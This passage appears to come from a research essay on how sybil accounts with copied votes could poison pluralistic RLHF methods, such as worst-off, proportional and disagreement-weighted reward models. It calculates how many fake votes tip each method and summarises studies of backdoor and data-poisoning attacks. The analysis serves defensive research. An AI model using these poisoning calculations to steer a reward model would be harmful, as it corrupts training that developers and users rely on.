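Under the worst-off rule, the result depends on which groups the sorting identifies. If it identifies only two, and puts the 50 herbal users with the 700 who prefer medicine, the best policy, ignoring the penalty for moving away from the reference model, recommends medicine half the time and waiting the other half. If it identifies all three, the best policy recommends the herbal remedy 55% of the time, waiting 25% and medicine 20%, and every group gets an average score of 5.7. This happens without any copies, and would happen whether there were five herbal users or 5,000.

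Under this rule, an attacker therefore needs the developer to recognise the group, but gains nothing from making it larger after that. The attacker may still need some copies to get the group recognised. The sorting is designed to predict as many votes as possible with a fixed number of groups, so a group that casts many votes is more likely to get its own model. If there are more real groups than that number allows, a copied group could also displace a sincere one.

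Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when the worst-off group is a minority. One likely reason is that a reward model trained on few votes is inaccurate. If so, extra copies of the group's votes would help an attacker even after the method has recognized the group. Their method, which learns traits the groups share, improved win rates by up to 20%.

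If the developer already recognises the herbal users, an attacker with 51 accounts could outnumber the 50 sincere members and steer the group towards one supplement, as under panel reweighting. The attacker would gain more here, because the group's preferences now determine more than half of the replies.

The rule also requires the developer to compare scores between groups, which votes alone don't allow. Adding 3 to every reward in one group's model leaves its Bradley–Terry predictions unchanged but can change which group looks worst off. An attacker might exploit whatever method the developer uses to put the groups on one scale. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that misreporting can help too.

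### Matching each group's share

Proportional methods give a small group a small share of the answers. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, do this without knowing who belongs to which group. For each answer i, they find u(i), its lowest share of the vote against any rival. People who rank an answer first vote for it every time, so they can't make up more than u(i) of the voters. The chatbot then gives answer i with probability

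u(i) / (sum of u over all the answers)

In the three-group example, u is 70% for the medicine, 30% for waiting and 5% for the herbal answer. The chatbot gives these answers 67%, 29% and 5% of the time, close to the true shares of 70%, 25% and 5%. The table shows how often each rule produces the herbal answer as the attacker adds copies.

| Copies added | Averaging | Worst-off rule, all three groups recognised | Proportional rule |
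|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 55% | 5% |
| 188 | 0% | 55% | 17% |
| 396 | 100% | 55% | 24% |
| 1,600 | 100% | 55% | 50% |

The proportional rule has no threshold, so even a small attack has a visible effect, but taking over the answers takes a far larger attack than it does under averaging.

Kim and colleagues also limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. In this example, the 50 herbal users could raise their answer's share from 4.8% to at most 5%. But the limit depends on the group's share of the voters, which copies inflate, so adding 188 copies raises the limit to 20%.

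Proportional rules also serve the majority less well. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, ordinary RLHF's choices won 78% of comparisons with a randomly chosen film, but it never recommended some people's favourites. The proportional rule's choices won only 60%, but each film's share of recommendations was at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first.

Another approach, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, preserves disagreement by having the reward model learn a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A developer could use the spread to avoid answers that some people strongly dislike, for example by judging each answer on its 10th percentile score. If the 50 herbal users out of 1,000 score the medicine −1 and everyone else scores it +1, the medicine passes. After 56 copies, more than 10% of the scores are −1, and it fails. Like the bridging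 rule, this would make it easier to block an answer than to promote one.

### Methods that look for disagreement

Some methods deliberately concentrate on votes that a general model gets wrong. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, build a reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and Israel, from annotators' votes in PRISM. They begin with a global reward model trained on broad preference data. They discard the votes it already predicts, keep those that disagree with it, and give less weight to the strongest disagreements, which are more likely to be mistakes or extreme views. The weight of a vote is

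min(1, exp((R(chosen) − R(rejected)) / T))

where R is the global model's score and T controls how quickly the weight falls.

This makes sense for sincere data. A vote that people in every country would cast teaches the model nothing about Chile. With one starting model, the method predicted 63.4% of votes on average, compared with 62.1% for ordinary training on all of a country's votes. That result used tuned settings, which also kept some votes that the global model weakly agreed with. Filtering didn't improve overall accuracy with a larger starting model. Filtering without the weights lowered overall accuracy to 46.9%, although it raised accuracy to 63% on the votes that disagreed with the global model.

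Copied votes would get through the same filter. Suppose the 1,000 users in the original two-answer example all live in one country, and the global model gives the herbal answer a 5% chance of beating the medicine. The filter discards all 950 votes for the medicine because the global model predicts them, and keeps the 50 herbal votes along with the attacker's 188 copies. The country's model then trains on 238 votes for the herbal answer and none against, so the attacker doesn't need to outnumber the users who prefer the medicine.

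The weights slow this down. If T is 1, each herbal vote counts for about 0.053 of a vote, and all 238 together count for 12.5. But if the global model had assigned the herbal answer a 45% probability, each vote would count for 0.82 and the total would be 195. The attacker would therefore do best to copy preferences that the global model rates only slightly below 50%. Oh and colleagues warn against treating disagreement with the global model as evidence of authentic cultural values.

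*One Adapts to Any* (2026) gives extra weight during training to users whose preferences its reward model predicts badly, so that the majority's preferences don't dominate. An attacker's accounts that copy a rare preference would probably get the extra weight too.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) presents a method that finds minority groups automatically. It measures how each pair of users' votes vary together, then calculates a weight for each user from the main pattern of agreement (the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix). In a test with a simulated hopping robot, 110 users wanted it to run forward and 40 wanted it to jump high. The weights fell into two clusters that closely matched these groups. Combining the votes within each cluster produced labels that were wrong about 1% of the time for the minority and never for the majority.

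One person with forty accounts could produce the same pattern. Earlier researchers used these weights to detect "cartels", small groups trying to push the result away from the truth. Chhan and colleagues redefine a cartel as a minority whose feedback consistently differs from the majority's. This could describe either sincere users or an attacker's accounts.

Their method requires every user to judge every pair, which makes an attack harder because there is a longer history to fake. It also finds a minority only when the two groups disagree about the behaviour they are judging. After more training, the robot could run and jump well at the same time, the groups' votes converged, and the clusters disappeared.

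### Attacks on similar methods

Researchers have attacked methods that protect minorities in classification, where a model learns correct labels instead of preferences. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested Just Train Twice, which trains an image classifier, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and repeats them when training a second classifier. The extra copies help with rare groups, such as blond men in a dataset of celebrity faces.

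The researchers poisoned 1% of that dataset with mislabelled pictures containing a trigger. The defender's own training method then amplified the attack by selecting 99.9% of the poisoned pictures for repetition, along with 96.7% of the pictures of blond men. The attack succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers stopped the method from repeating poisoned pictures.

Wrong labels make examples hard to learn, so this result may not carry over to copied preferences. The effect was much weaker for an attack on a bird dataset that used correct labels and slightly altered pictures. Repetition raised that attack's success rate from 13% to 20%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also combined minority protection with a poisoning filter. A strict filter removed too many minority examples for the protection to work, and a lenient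 one left enough poisoned examples for the protection to amplify.

An older experiment comes closer to copying because the attacker could add real records unchanged. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants, and required some classifiers to have similar error rates for Black and white defendants. The most effective attack mostly added records from the smallest group when defendants were divided by race and outcome.

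Classifiers without the fairness rule largely ignored these records, but those with the rule had to fit some of them and became less accurate for everyone else. When the attacker added records equal to 20% of the clean data, the fair classifiers became little better than always predicting the most common outcome. The attack also made them less fair. When the added records equaled 10% of the clean data, one fair classifier's gap in error rates on new data rose from 6 to 37 percentage points.

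The attacker could choose from unusually hard cases that the researchers had removed from the clean data, so the added records were not typical of the group. Still, the experiment shows that real, unaltered records can do more damage when a model has to treat a small group as equal to a large one.

### Keeping a preference with the people who share it

A developer can avoid many of these problems by giving different people different answers. If each user has a separate reward model, the seller's 188 accounts receive herbal advice and nobody else's answers change. The attack would be pointless, because those accounts don't buy supplements. With a separate model for each group, the seller could influence only the people who choose the herbal group, but those people may be the seller's best customers.

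In practice, personal models are rarely separate. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) recommends a large set of parameters shared by all users and a much smaller set for each person, which lets the model adapt to someone after only a few votes. But planted votes also help train the shared parameters, so they could change answers for people who never asked for herbal advice, much as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins spread beyond the personality that OpenAI had rewarded.

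Newcomers are another weak point, because the system has to guess their tastes from very little. Suppose herbal users choose long answers 80% of the time and everyone else does so 40% of the time. A newcomer picks a long answer twice. If the system takes the groups' sizes into account, it should estimate a 17% chance that this person belongs with the 50 herbal users. After the attacker adds 188 copies, the estimate is just over 50%, so the number of copies matters again, and the newcomer may start getting herbal advice without asking for it. Letting people choose their group would prevent the mistake, but many won't bother, and the developer still needs a default for them.

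### Fixing the groups with outside evidence

The developer can also decide in advance which groups count, using surveys or census figures instead of patterns in the votes. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish groups that researchers have measured from groups that a model has inferred. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only 29 named both a clear aim and a measured population to judge it against. An attacker can't add a group to a fixed list by opening accounts, or increase a group's weight that way if the developer takes the weight from outside figures.

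Attackers can still join an existing group. Suppose 3% of users are over 80, and the 1,000 honest voters include 30 from that group, of whom two prefer herbal advice. If all 188 of the seller's accounts claim to be over 80, they raise the herbal share within the group to 87%. With the group's weight fixed at 3%, the overall herbal share rises from 5% to only 7.4%, rather than the 20% it would reach without fixed weights. But under a worst-off rule, this small group could set the objective for everyone. The developer therefore has to verify who belongs to each group as well as how large it is. Narrower groups are harder to protect because an attacker has fewer honest voters to outnumber.

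Fixed groups can also fail to separate out the minority that the developer wants to protect. If the 50 herbal users are spread evenly across ages and regions, they make up about 5% of every group. Each group as a whole appears content with the medicine, so a rule based on finding the worst-off group will not identify the herbal users.
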